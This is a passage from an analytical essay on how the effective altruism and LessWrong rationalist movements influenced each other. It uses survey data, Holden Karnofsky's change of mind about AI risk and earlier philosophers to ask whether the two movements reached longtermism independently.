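LessWrong opened in February 2009, and Yudkowsky moved his essays there from *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. That November, Ord and MacAskill formally founded Giving What We Can in Oxford.

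At first the two groups mostly wrote about different things. Karnofsky, who was reading LessWrong at the time, believes effective giving was a rare topic there until mid-2010, when the site published an article urging readers to give generously and carefully. Later that year it offered a $100 prize for the best article on efficient charity. So rationalists were learning about effective giving from people like Karnofsky and Ord while effective altruists were learning about AI from rationalists.

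The founders of effective giving in Oxford knew the argument about AI for years before most of them acted on it. MacAskill recalls that Ord used to argue with LessWrong users about whether to focus on global health, and would point out that Giving What We Can was at least doing something. MacAskill sat through five-hour seminars on superintelligence at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, but decided that he could achieve more by building a movement of donors than by adding one more person to those discussions.

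The links in Oxford lasted. In late 2011, members of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours met to name the charity that would run both. "Rational altruism" was a leading candidate for the movement's name, but they chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. The charity later became Effective Ventures, whose *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) lists the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute as organisations with a similar mission. Philosophers at these two institutes developed much of the academic case for longtermism. Effective Ventures had advised both and sometimes helped to fund them, and it shared an office with the Global Priorities Institute.

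The movements first met on a large scale at the Effective Altruism Summit, which the Californian organisation Leverage Research hosted from June 30 to July 6, 2013, according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*. The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit Day 1* lists eight organisations that introduced themselves on the Sunday, including Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, the Center for Applied Rationality and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

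The Center's staff also taught some of their usual classes. In CFAR's *Helping effective altruists be even more effective*, Leverage's director, Geoff Anders, says he invited them because "rationality is an essential part of effective altruism". He hoped each guest would leave with at least one new thinking tool. *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, written the following week, describes the summit as a gathering of all the movement's major strands. The four areas were poverty, animals, the far future and "metacharity" (helping other donors and charities do more good).

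After that, the two movements shared more and more. In 2015 effective altruists held a conference at Google's headquarters with a panel on the risks of AI, and one journalist came away worried that existential risk was crowding out poverty as a cause. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism rebuilt the EA Forum with LessWrong's software. But a member of the Sydney group remembers that, from about 2014, it held joint events with local rationalists and transhumanists mainly to get enough people to attend.

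MacAskill has described effective altruism as the confluence of three movements: GiveWell, LessWrong and Giving What We Can. If he is right, some effective altruists were rationalists from the start, so at best we can ask what people in the other two groups believed before they had much to do with LessWrong.

### How many came through LessWrong

*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, asked 813 self-described effective altruists where they had first heard of the movement. LessWrong was the most common answer, given by 255 people (31%). Friends came next with 119, and Giving What We Can had 82. LessWrong also came first when people named what had helped them get more involved.

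The true share may have been lower, because Hurford and colleagues advertised the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. At least 288 of the 813 respondents arrived through the LessWrong link. But 80,000 Hours had recently asked its own members the same question, and they ranked LessWrong second, behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. So LessWrong was probably one of the movement's two or three largest sources of members.

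LessWrong's share then fell to 8.2% by 2020. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss) lists it among the sources that had become less common, while more people were arriving through 80,000 Hours, university groups and personal contacts. LessWrong was still below 10% in 2024, but Scott Alexander's blog, another rationalist route, rose from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024.

Rationalists didn't all become effective altruists in return. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 664 of 3,060 respondents, or about 22%, identified as effective altruists.

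These figures show where people first heard of the movement, which may not be where they got their beliefs. Poverty was still the most popular cause in the 2014 survey, even though more people had found the movement through LessWrong than through any other source. Someone who first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours in 2024 didn't necessarily come to longtermism independently of rationalism, even if she had never visited LessWrong, because 80,000 Hours had been recommending work on existential risk for years by then. The two movements shared ideas in the early 2010s, and that affects everyone who arrived later.

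### Karnofsky changes his mind

Karnofsky met people from the rationalist community in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote in 2016 while running Open Philanthropy, he says that Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman then told him about AI risk and gave him Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste. He found it fascinating, but when he tried such arguments on his friends, they generally thought the arguments seemed "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

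In June 2010, on GiveWell's blog, he said that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, was a good place to send money. He planned to attend its annual summit and said he might change his mind in either direction.

On May 11, 2012, Karnofsky posted a long critique on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Institute wanted to work out how to design a powerful AI with goals that were good for people. He asked readers to imagine that it had finished such a design and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it. He still thought there was a more than 90% chance that switching the AI on would end in disaster, because one small mistake would be enough to cause it.

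He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps compares routes and shows the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He called software like this a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that acts on its own conclusions, and he expected advanced AI to work the same way. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify donating, and noted that the Institute's own leaders rejected it too. He thought withholding donations would probably help the Institute's mission. The Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and largely accepted the criticisms, or at least that the Institute hadn't answered them clearly.

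In the same post, Karnofsky called reducing existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy". So by 2012 he already took the danger of extinction seriously. He disagreed about AI and about whether these particular people could do anything useful.

Karnofsky says the question that mattered most to him was why so few experts seemed worried if AI was so dangerous. In 2012 he assumed they had good counterarguments that they hadn't bothered to publish. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues mostly turned out to have no particular reason for dismissing the danger. They weren't interested, or they were afraid of looking silly.

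Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, thought it made much the same case as the Institute, and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it got a lot of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real. None of the critics Karnofsky read convinced him, and none used his own argument about tools. Meanwhile, researchers were making rapid progress with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does and so seemed more likely to produce agents than tools. After a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015, he concluded that he had been wrong about the experts.

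He appears to have changed his mind because the evidence contradicted his prediction. Much of that evidence came from people outside both movements. Many of them had never heard LessWrong's arguments, so they are unlikely to have been repeating those arguments.

But Karnofsky also had far more contact with effective altruists in those years. He visited Britain in 2014 and 2015, and he shared a house with the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. Karnofsky considers his social circle a factor in his change of mind, "though a relatively minor one". He may be right, but people aren't good at judging how much their friends influence them, and the timing doesn't show whether he is. The events he counts as evidence also had much to do with the people who had been trying to persuade him. Bostrom wrote the book, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded,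 held the conference.

In a shorter account, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky writes that his changes of view were driven partly "by each other". Agreeing with effective altruists about AI raised his opinion of their judgment, which in turn made their arguments about AI more credible to him. Each step is reasonable, but together they risk counting the same evidence twice, because his trust in their judgment already rested partly on agreeing with them about AI.

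A skeptic's change of mind is still worth more than an enthusiast's. Suppose Karnofsky would have accepted a sound case for AI safety 30% of the time and an unsound one only 5% of the time. His agreement would then multiply an outsider's odds by six. If there was also a one in ten chance that his friends would have won him over whatever the merits, it would multiply them by

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 2.6

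That is nearly as much as one of the fully independent endorsements in the earlier example. If the chance were one in two, the figure would be only 1.2. The lower chance seems closer to the truth, because he had known these people for eight years and publicly told donors not to fund them.

So contact gave Karnofsky the idea and probably made him return to it, but argument and evidence seem to have mostly persuaded him. He accepted that AI was dangerous and that donors could do something about it, but he says much less about the value of people in the distant future. His case is therefore better evidence of how people came to worry about AI risk than of how they came to longtermism. According to Wiblin, he has since joined Anthropic, which has a large stake in the question, though he changed his mind years earlier.

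### Moving apart

In recent years some effective altruists have tried to distance their movement from rationalism. By 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had stopped funding projects connected with the rationalist community. Moskovitz didn't fully explain why, but his reasons seem to have included a long series of problems and a conference that year that drew criticism over some guests' views on race. The conference was held at Lighthaven, a venue run by LessWrong's owners.

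Other effective altruists were happy to do without the Berkeley social scene and its jargon, but they worried that their movement would lose the habit of testing beliefs against evidence, which it needed and had learned largely from rationalists. They argued that if effective altruists talked to rationalists less, somebody else would have to teach that habit.

The change at 80,000 Hours in 2025 also created distance between the movements. The charity now concentrated on AGI, so its staff expected to send some readers directly to the AI safety community instead of to effective altruism, as they might once have done. By 2026 the movements' best-known figures also had different priorities. Yudkowsky wanted a global ban on advanced AI, while MacAskill was writing about who should guide the future after it arrives. Outsiders still found the differences hard to see, and Marshall's "ERL" dates from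 that September.

Rationalists have stayed interested in AI since Moskovitz's money stopped, but this is weak evidence that the two movements reached longtermism independently. Yudkowsky was working on AI more than a decade before Open Philanthropy took it up, so he could be expected to continue without its funding. The separation in 2024 also doesn't make the movements' earlier agreement independent, because they had already exchanged ideas by then.

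### People who belonged to neither movement

Because the two movements have so little separate history, it helps to look at people who had some of the same ideas or methods without belonging to either.

Henry Sidgwick made most of the moral argument for longtermism in 1874. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he refused to discount future happiness and argued that a utilitarian should want a larger population whenever that increases total happiness, even if the average falls. But he had no list of technologies that might end human history and no way to compare the cost of preventing them. His case shows that someone can reach longtermism's moral premises without transhumanism or LessWrong, and can hold them without drawing its practical conclusions.

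Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the source of the comparison between two nuclear wars that Yglesias adapted. He thought extinction would be far worse than a war with a few survivors because most of human history may still be to come. Parfit reached this view long before either movement existed, which is good evidence that a moral philosopher can reach it without rationalists. But he taught at Oxford, where Ord and MacAskill studied, and effective altruists read him closely, so his work isn't evidence that they reached it without help.

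The astronomer Carl Sagan is a better test because he did the arithmetic. Writing about nuclear winter in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983, he supposed that humanity might last another ten million years and estimated that 500 trillion people were yet to be born. A war that caused extinction would therefore be about a million times worse than one that killed hundreds of millions. Greaves and MacAskill made a very similar calculation with 10¹⁴ lives almost forty years later. Sagan started from a physical danger, counted people who didn't exist yet, and multiplied. He used the result to argue for reducing nuclear arsenals, which he also had other reasons to support.

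The Canadian philosopher John Leslie wrote a book about human extinction, *The End of the World* (1996). He put the risk at about 30% over the next five centuries and argued that extinction would be a moral disaster. He also defended the "doomsday argument", an attempt to infer from our place in history that humanity probably won't last much longer. Leslie developed these views outside both movements, but Bostrom studied his work and built on it, so Leslie influenced both.

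Concern for the future can also lead to other priorities, such as the environment. In MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, complains that longtermists have hijacked an idea from legal scholars and economists of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. Those scholars wrote about fairness between generations and were mainly concerned with the environment. They agreed that future people count, but they didn't conclude that AI was the most important problem. Effective altruists and rationalists seem to have drawn that conclusion because they also shared beliefs about technology, and they were in closest contact over those beliefs.

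The opposite test is whether people who share the movements' methods become longtermists. Development economists have spent decades measuring what aid achieves for its cost, often with randomized trials, and GiveWell has relied heavily on their work. Few of them have become longtermists, so measuring cost-effectiveness isn't enough to lead people to longtermism. But this is only a partial test of effective altruism, because development economists have usually chosen to work on poverty before they measure anything. Effective altruists are open to any cause, and this openness, more than the measuring, leads them to consider the longtermist argument.

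Forecasters provide a similar test for the rationalists. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some people are unusually good at predicting world events and that practice and training help. These "superforecasters" put numbers on their uncertainty, keep score and revise their views often, as rationalists try to do. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. Those forecasts predate ChatGPT and the large advances in AI since.

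Most superforecasters haven't become longtermists, but their estimate of the risk from AI isn't low enough to explain why. It is almost four times the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assumed in their case for AI safety. A superforecaster could accept that probability and still fund bednets because she doubts that donations reduce the risk, or because she gives little weight to people who may never exist. Training in judgment can improve her estimate of the danger, but she also needs a moral view to decide how many future lives to count.

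## What surveys show about who accepts longtermism

Superforecasters share many of the rationalists' methods, but few have become longtermists. Surveys of effective altruists and rationalists give some idea of who does. If people are persuaded by the arguments for longtermism, members should move toward it as they spend more time with those arguments, whatever cause first attracted them to the movement. If people who disagree tend to leave, longtermists will be more common among committed members even if nobody has changed their mind. If effective altruists got the belief from rationalists, those who belong to LessWrong should hold it more often than equally committed members who don't.

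### Agreement with longtermism itself

About 3,000 people rated causes in the effective altruists' own survey in late 2022. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* (2024) that 46% agreed that our influence on the very distant future is "the most important consideration when it comes to doing good", and 37% disagreed. Somewhat agreeing and somewhat disagreeing were each more common than choosing the middle option, so the movement seems to have a longtermist camp and a skeptical camp. The statement is close to strong longtermism, and some of those who rejected it may well accept the weak version.

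Two-thirds of the same people were comfortable supporting projects with a small chance of a large impact. Only 37% said they were roughly risk-neutral even if this made them more likely to achieve nothing, while 41% disagreed. People who accepted one of these statements tended to accept the other, and to accept longtermism too. They were also more likely to favor work on AI and less likely to favor work on poverty or climate change. We should see this pattern if expected value reasoning leads people to longtermism.

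The survey team said that comfort with long shots predicted support for longtermist causes about as well as belief in longtermism did. They suspect that members disagree mainly about what kind of evidence to trust, and only secondarily about the far future. Similarly, in their unpublished work with the general public, doubts that anyone can influence the far future turned people against longtermism more than a lack of concern for future generations did.

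None of these attitudes was strongly associated with support for work on pandemics or nuclear war. That fits the view that many people want to prevent catastrophes for ordinary reasons.

By 2024, AI risk had risen to tie with global poverty as the movement's top-rated cause, while average agreement with the longtermist statement had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Growing belief in longtermism therefore can't explain the growing concern about AI, and people were probably reacting to the progress of AI itself. But only about 1,850 people rated causes that year, so the change might also reflect who had stopped answering.

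### Why committed members are more longtermist

In 2022, 47% of highly engaged members gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% gave it only to neartermist ones. Among less engaged members, neartermists were slightly ahead, by 31% to 26%. (The survey team counted AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other existential risks as longtermist causes, though people can support work on them for the sake of the present generation.)

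When respondents to the 2024 survey were asked to divide the movement's resources, highly engaged members gave longtermist causes 38.9% and less engaged members gave them 29.7%. The difference was larger for causes that help people in the near term, which got 29.6% from highly engaged members and 45.8% from less engaged ones. More engaged members therefore favor the far future more, animals somewhat more, and poor people a good deal less.

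The same pattern appears among the movement's leaders. In August 2023, 38 people invited to a planning meeting for the movement's main organisations answered a similar question. On average, they wanted 65% of the movement's resources to go to reducing existential risk, including 47% for AI, and 14% to helping people in the near term. A few months later, about 600 ordinary members wanted 39% to go to existential risks and 30% to global health and poverty.

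It's tempting to conclude that people become longtermists as they learn more. But we would see the same results if nobody ever changed their mind. Suppose that newcomers have the views of the less engaged members of 2022, and that some of them go on to become highly engaged. The last column shows how many from each group would have to do so to produce the 2022 results without any persuasion. (It assumes that half of the longtermists do, since only the ratios matter.)

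| Causes given the highest rating | Less engaged members | Highly engaged members | Newcomers who become highly engaged, if nobody changes their mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longtermist only | 26% | 47% | 50% |
| Neartermist only | 31% | 13% | 12% |
| Both or neither | 43% | 40% | 26% |

Longtermists would need to be about four times as likely as neartermists to get deeply involved. That difference is big but not absurd, given what the movement offers each group. Newcomers who worry about AI can find fellowships, conferences and jobs at effective altruist organisations, while those who worry about malaria may do the most good by becoming doctors and donating part of their salaries.

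Persuasion could produce the same figures. If every newcomer became highly engaged, 18 of every 31 neartermists would have to stop ranking only neartermist causes at the top, and the number of longtermists would have to rise by 21 for every hundred newcomers. We can't tell from one survey of people's present views which of these happened, or how much of each.

Part of the gap may come from how the survey measures engagement. Its description of the highest level mentions leading a local group or working for an effective altruist organisation. One commenter pointed out that people who care about global health more often donate or work elsewhere, so they will count as less engaged even if they are just as committed. The survey team agreed that engagement isn't the same as commitment, but said the gap also appears with other measures. Even people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge were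 more likely than others to favor longtermist causes.

Funding could also make committed members more longtermist, by affecting who stays and what those who stay come to believe. Another commenter cited an estimate that Open Philanthropy provided 72% of the funding for building the movement, and that most of this money went to longtermist work. The people invited to the 2023 meeting rated their organisations' deference to Open Philanthropy's priorities at 4.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (total).

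The survey of about 600 members provides direct evidence that the movement's choice of causes helped determine whether some people joined. While 57% thought they would probably have joined even if the movement had paid little attention to the cause that interested them most at the time, 32% thought they probably wouldn't have.

### People who changed their minds

The best evidence for persuasion comes from asking people which causes they used to favor. Of the 1,944 people who answered this question in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% said they had favored a different cause when they first got involved. Of the earlier causes they named, 57% were global poverty and 11% were climate change.

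The survey also made respondents choose one broad cause, and 41% chose the long-term future. Of these, 55% had changed cause since joining, whereas 84% of those who chose global poverty had favored it all along.

Many people did change their priorities, so selection alone can't explain these figures. But nearly half of those who chose the long-term future apparently arrived with much the same priorities, so nothing they heard after joining can have persuaded them. Some of the 22% may also have switched between two longtermist causes, such as pandemics and AI. Among people who stopped prioritizing poverty, AI was the most common new choice, but most chose other causes.

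Even these answers are biased, because people who leave the movement don't usually take its survey. Suppose 100 people join because of poverty and 100 because of the far future, and 30 from each group switch to the other cause. If half of the people who now favor poverty then leave, the next survey will include 30 people who switched to the far future and only 15 who switched to poverty. The arguments for longtermism will seem twice as convincing, although each side persuaded the same number of people.

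If nearly everyone joins out of concern about poverty, most changes of cause will be away from poverty, even if people pick their new causes at random.

People who had changed cause had been involved in effective altruism only slightly longer than those who hadn't, at 3.6 years on average compared with 3.2. A larger difference would be expected if people came to accept longtermism gradually. In the 2018 survey, how long ago people had first heard of effective altruism also made little difference to their priorities, once other characteristics were held constant. How deeply they were involved mattered much more.

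Researchers would have to follow the same newcomers for years, including those who left, to separate persuasion from selection. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that without such data it can't tell whether a cause became more popular because members changed their minds or because different people answered. Even such data might not show whether a newcomer became a longtermist because she found the argument convincing or because she wanted to fit in with her friends. Researchers could learn more by giving randomly chosen newcomers different introductory readings and asking about their priorities a year later.

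LessWrong's census has the same difficulty. Its organizer wants to know what makes people more rational, and *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) encourages people who are only "rationalist adjacent" to take part as an "active control group". These people are useful for comparison, but they chose how involved to be, so they may have differed from the rationalists from the start.

### LessWrong members among effective altruists

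The belief is more common among effective altruists who use LessWrong, as we would expect if it spread through contact between the movements. In 2018, LessWrong members were more likely than other respondents to make AI their top priority. People who had come to effective altruism through Giving What We Can were more likely to choose poverty and less likely to choose AI.

In the 2019 results, after adjusting for engagement, sex, age and other characteristics, Rethink Priorities found that LessWrong members were 20 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future, with a margin of error of about 7 points. People who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to choose it. People who came to effective altruism through The Life You Can Save, the charity that grew out of Singer's work on poverty, were 16 points more likely to choose poverty, and those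 who came through Giving What We Can were 10 points more likely.

This is a large difference, but it doesn't explain most of the longtermism among effective altruists. If a fifth of the respondents were LessWrong members, about 37% of the others must have chosen the long-term future for the overall figure to reach 41%. Even if half were members, about 31% of the others must have chosen it. So the belief was common among people who didn't use LessWrong, though by 2019 they could have picked it up from 80,000 Hours or from a friend who used LessWrong.

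The 20-point difference does not show that LessWrong changed anybody's mind, because an effective altruist who already worries about AI has good reason to join a site where people discuss it every day. The statistical model included information about groups, diet, politics and routes into the movement, but it accounted for only about 15% of the variation in which cause people chose, so two members with the same background and friends could easily disagree about the far future. The 2018 model did little better.

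The results for Giving What We Can also depended on the question. People who came to effective altruism through it tended to favor work on poverty, but by 2022 people who had taken its pledge tended to favor longtermist causes. Some of them may have started with poverty and later been persuaded of longtermism, or longtermists who joined by another route may have decided to pledge.

### Effective altruists among LessWrong readers

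LessWrong's 2023 census had 558 respondents. Most of them rated how well various labels described them, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Label | Average | Above the midpoint | Below the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rationalist | 5.4 | 78% | 12% |
| Effective altruist | 4.0 | 44% | 37% |
| Longtermist | 4.0 | 43% | 35% |
| Risk-neutral | 3.1 | 14% | 63% |

These rationalists were about evenly divided on longtermism, and so were the effective altruists of 2022, at 46% to 37%. One survey question was about a label and the other about a demanding claim, so the similarity in results is partly coincidence. But on these numbers, neither movement is close to a consensus.

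When the census asked rationalists whether they considered themselves members of the effective altruism movement, 28% said yes, 35% said "sorta" and 37% said no. If the 37% who said no lean toward longtermism about as often as the others, that would be good evidence that rationalists can come to it without effective altruism. If nearly all the longtermists are also effective altruists, they probably got the belief from that movement, or else the same moral views led them to both. The averages would be the same either way, so we can't tell from them which is true.

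In general, rationalists are not unusually generous donors. Among respondents who answered a question about charity, the median amount given in the past year was $100. Many had little income to give from, but people can also enjoy arguments about trillions of lives without organizing their own lives around helping others.

The low score for risk neutrality is surprising, because someone who accepts a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives purely for the expected value is risk-neutral about lives. Only 14% of rationalists leaned toward risk neutrality, but 43% leaned toward longtermism. Almost the same people rated both labels, so at least two-thirds of the longtermists who did so must have placed themselves at the midpoint or below on risk neutrality. Perhaps they were thinking about their savings, where caution makes sense for almost everybody.

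They may also not think the probabilities are tiny. In the 2024 census, half of those who answered put the chance that a catastrophe will kill more than 90% of humanity by 2100 at 30% or higher. A person doesn't have to be risk-neutral or a longtermist to want to prevent something that likely. This supports the view that the two movements agree more about the danger than about the far future.

The census has become a less reliable guide to rationalists in general. More than 3,000 people took it in 2016, but only 279 did in 2024, about half of whom had taken it before. The people who keep answering are probably the most attached to the community. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, has a far larger and more casual audience. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers the blog's latest survey, which 5,975 people took. Among those who answered the relevant questions, about 12% called themselves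 effective altruists without qualification, and 13% called themselves rationalists. Many people read rationalist writing for years without joining either movement.

### What members think of the shift

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that works on AI alignment, surveyed about 250 people who each spent more than five hours a week on one of effective altruism's causes. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about 30% of them considered the movement's shift toward longtermism a good thing and about 35% didn't. Only 25% thought longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, while 45% disagreed. On average, respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI or other existential risks.

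These were active members, so the results seem to contradict the finding that support for longtermism rises with engagement. A member of the EA Survey team objected that the team's larger surveys had included more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations, who put AI and pandemics first. "Promising" is also ambiguous, because people may use it for a young field with room to grow rather than for the field that should get the most money. AE Studio replied that the two surveys had asked different people different questions, and accepted that the larger survey was the better guide to how members would divide resources.

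Both results can be right, because a member might spend her career on AI safety and still want effective altruism to keep several causes, thinking that a movement with one cause would stop looking for better ones. AE Studio also recruited people from more than ten cause areas, which may have given supporters of the smaller causes more weight than they have in the movement as a whole. I expect the larger survey is closer to the truth about which causes active members put first, but it didn't measure whether they liked the movement's change of direction.

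The participants also guessed how others would answer, and they greatly overestimated support for longtermism. So newcomers who defer to experienced members may be following a consensus that doesn't exist.

### Temperament

Some evidence also supports the idea that a shared temperament explains the agreement. In 2022, men and younger members were more likely to favor longtermist causes, even at the same level of engagement. LessWrong's members are mostly young, and 89% of respondents to the 2023 census were male at birth.

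AE Studio compared the effective altruists it surveyed with a separate group of AI alignment researchers. Both groups scored low on traditionalism, but the effective altruists scored higher on compassion and the alignment researchers scored higher on valuing individual liberty. There were about two men for every woman among the effective altruists and nine for every woman among the researchers.

Attitudes are hard to interpret because the surveys measure them after people have joined. Members who are comfortable with long shots may have become longtermists for that reason, or they may have learned to accept long shots from longtermists. Age and sex are more useful because adopting longtermism doesn't change them.

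But the difference between men and women is too small to explain much of the gap between LessWrong members and other effective altruists. In the 2018 survey of effective altruists, 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women made AI their top priority. At those rates, 21% of a group that was nine-tenths male would choose AI, compared with 18% of a group that was two-thirds male, a gap of 3 points. LessWrong members were 20 points more likely than other effective altruists to choose the long-term future, even after Rethink Priorities adjusted for sex.
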